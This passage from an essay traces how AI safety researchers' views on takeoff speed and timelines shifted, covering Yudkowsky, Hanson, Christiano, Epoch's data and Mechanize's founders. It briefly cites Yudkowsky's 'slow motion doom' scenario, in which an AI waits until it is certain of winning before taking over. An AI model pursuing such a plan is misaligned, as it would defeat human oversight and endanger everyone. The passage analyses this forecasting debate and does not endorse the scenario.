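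Yudkowsky had moved somewhat by 2021, when MIRI published a series of conversations between him and several researchers. In one, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donates to AI safety work, suggested the term "the edge" for the point past which an AI improves itself all the way to superintelligence, and "the fall" for what follows. Yudkowsky added that a "slide" might come before the edge, with systems improving as developers add computing power and training. He was still confident about the edge, but said his theory did not strongly predict how fast the slide would be.

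This gave gradual progress a larger role in Yudkowsky's view than it had in 2008. But he attributed the change to what deep learning had done in the 2010s and did not credit Hanson or Christiano. The change did not reassure him either. When Tallinn said there was a real chance of "slow motion doom", in which an AI takes its time to be certain of winning, Yudkowsky answered that this would look to people like nothing was happening until they all died.

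Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued directly that autumn, and had trouble finding near-term predictions on which they clearly disagreed. They did disagree about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. If we take the figures as exactly 8% and 16%, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's picture a 67% chance of being the better one, which is a modest change based on a single result in mathematics.

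Events may well have persuaded more people of slow takeoff than its defenders did. By 2023 millions of people were using chatbots from several competing companies, and no system had taken over the world. Someone who had never heard of Hanson could easily conclude from this that takeoff would be slow. Hanson probably helped by keeping the alternative available, since people who began to doubt a sudden takeoff during the 2010s could find the case against it already worked out in a book that MIRI itself had published.

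### Who uses Epoch's data

Sevilla's claim that *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* rely heavily on Epoch's work is easier to check, and it is clearly true of the first. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used Epoch's estimates to trace the growth in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also used Epoch's finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to roughly a third each year. Compute was also roughly tripling each year, so the two together gave about a tenfold annual gain. He extended this trend to 2027 and concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by then.

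Besiroglu, Erdil and Sevilla all co-wrote Epoch's paper on language-model algorithms, and all three rejected Aschenbrenner's conclusion. Besiroglu even used a similar trend in compute to argue for a long wait. They disagreed about how much ability each thousandfold increase in compute buys, and Epoch's data could not settle that.

The claim is true of *AI 2027*, with a qualification. *AI 2027* drew on Epoch's figures on chips and training runs to forecast how much computing power AI companies would have. But Kokotajlo and Lifland relied mainly on their own estimates for the most dramatic part of the scenario, the few months between an AI that codes better than any person and one that far outdoes the best human researchers.

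One way to distinguish using someone's data from agreeing with them is to ask what would have changed the conclusion. Davidson and Houlden, who think a software intelligence explosion is more likely than not, started with Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for the returns to research in computer vision and adjusted it to 1.2. If Epoch had found 0.7, the same proportional adjustments would have given 0.6, and their central estimate would have been that progress slows down. Epoch's measurement therefore had a large influence on their conclusion. Erdil and Barnett's opinion that an explosion was unlikely had very little influence, since Davidson and Houlden considered their argument about compute and rejected most of it.

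Anthropic's use of Epoch's scale for grading how much of its research AI does is a similar case. Epoch defined the levels, and Anthropic drew its own conclusions from the results. This gives Epoch real influence, because a community that measures automation on Epoch's scale will tend to ask Epoch's questions. But that influence doesn't particularly spread scepticism about AI risk, and Aschenbrenner's essays probably did more to shorten readers' timelines than Epoch's researchers did to lengthen them.

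### The reasons people give for changing their minds

It is hard to find a prominent member of the community who publicly changed a forecast or a view on policy and named Hanson, Sevilla or one of Mechanize's founders as the reason. When people do give reasons, they usually mention events. Yudkowsky cited deep learning, and a commenter in the forum discussion of Mechanize wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had convinced them that alignment was less likely to be very easy. The dissenters also cite events. Erdil cited AI companies' revenue, and Sevilla cited the way "the situation unfolded".

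These explanations are not wholly reliable, because people may find it less embarrassing to say that the world changed than that an opponent was right. A dissenter can also affect how people interpret an event. For example, a reader of Hanson might take competition between AI companies as a sign that no single project will win. Both the argument and the event would have shaped that view, and even the reader might not know which mattered more.

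Agreement is also poor evidence of influence. Sevilla wrote about the danger of concentrated power ten months before the summit survey showed how many people there shared his concern. But Forethought published a long report on AI-enabled coups in April 2025, the same month as Sevilla's posts, and some of its readers were much closer to the people who plan such meetings. Sevilla may simply have noticed the same danger at about the same time.

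The dissenters seem to have persuaded hardly anyone that AI should come sooner. If minorities influence opinions more than factual beliefs, the dissenters should have done better here than on takeoff, because whether to speed up AI depends heavily on how much future generations count. Their conduct may explain part of the failure, since two of the Epoch staff who argued for faster AI in 2025 were by then founding a company to bring it about. Another likely reason is that safety researchers can accept a slower takeoff without losing their jobs or friends, but may have to give up both if they decide that AI should come sooner.

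Whatever the dissenters' arguments about timelines had achieved before, events in 2026 pushed the community further from their view. That could reverse if AI companies automate most of their own research and progress still fails to accelerate. Many people would then come to agree with Erdil about the importance of compute, and most of them would probably say that the evidence changed their minds. They would be largely right, though some would have known what evidence to look for because Erdil and Barnett had told them.
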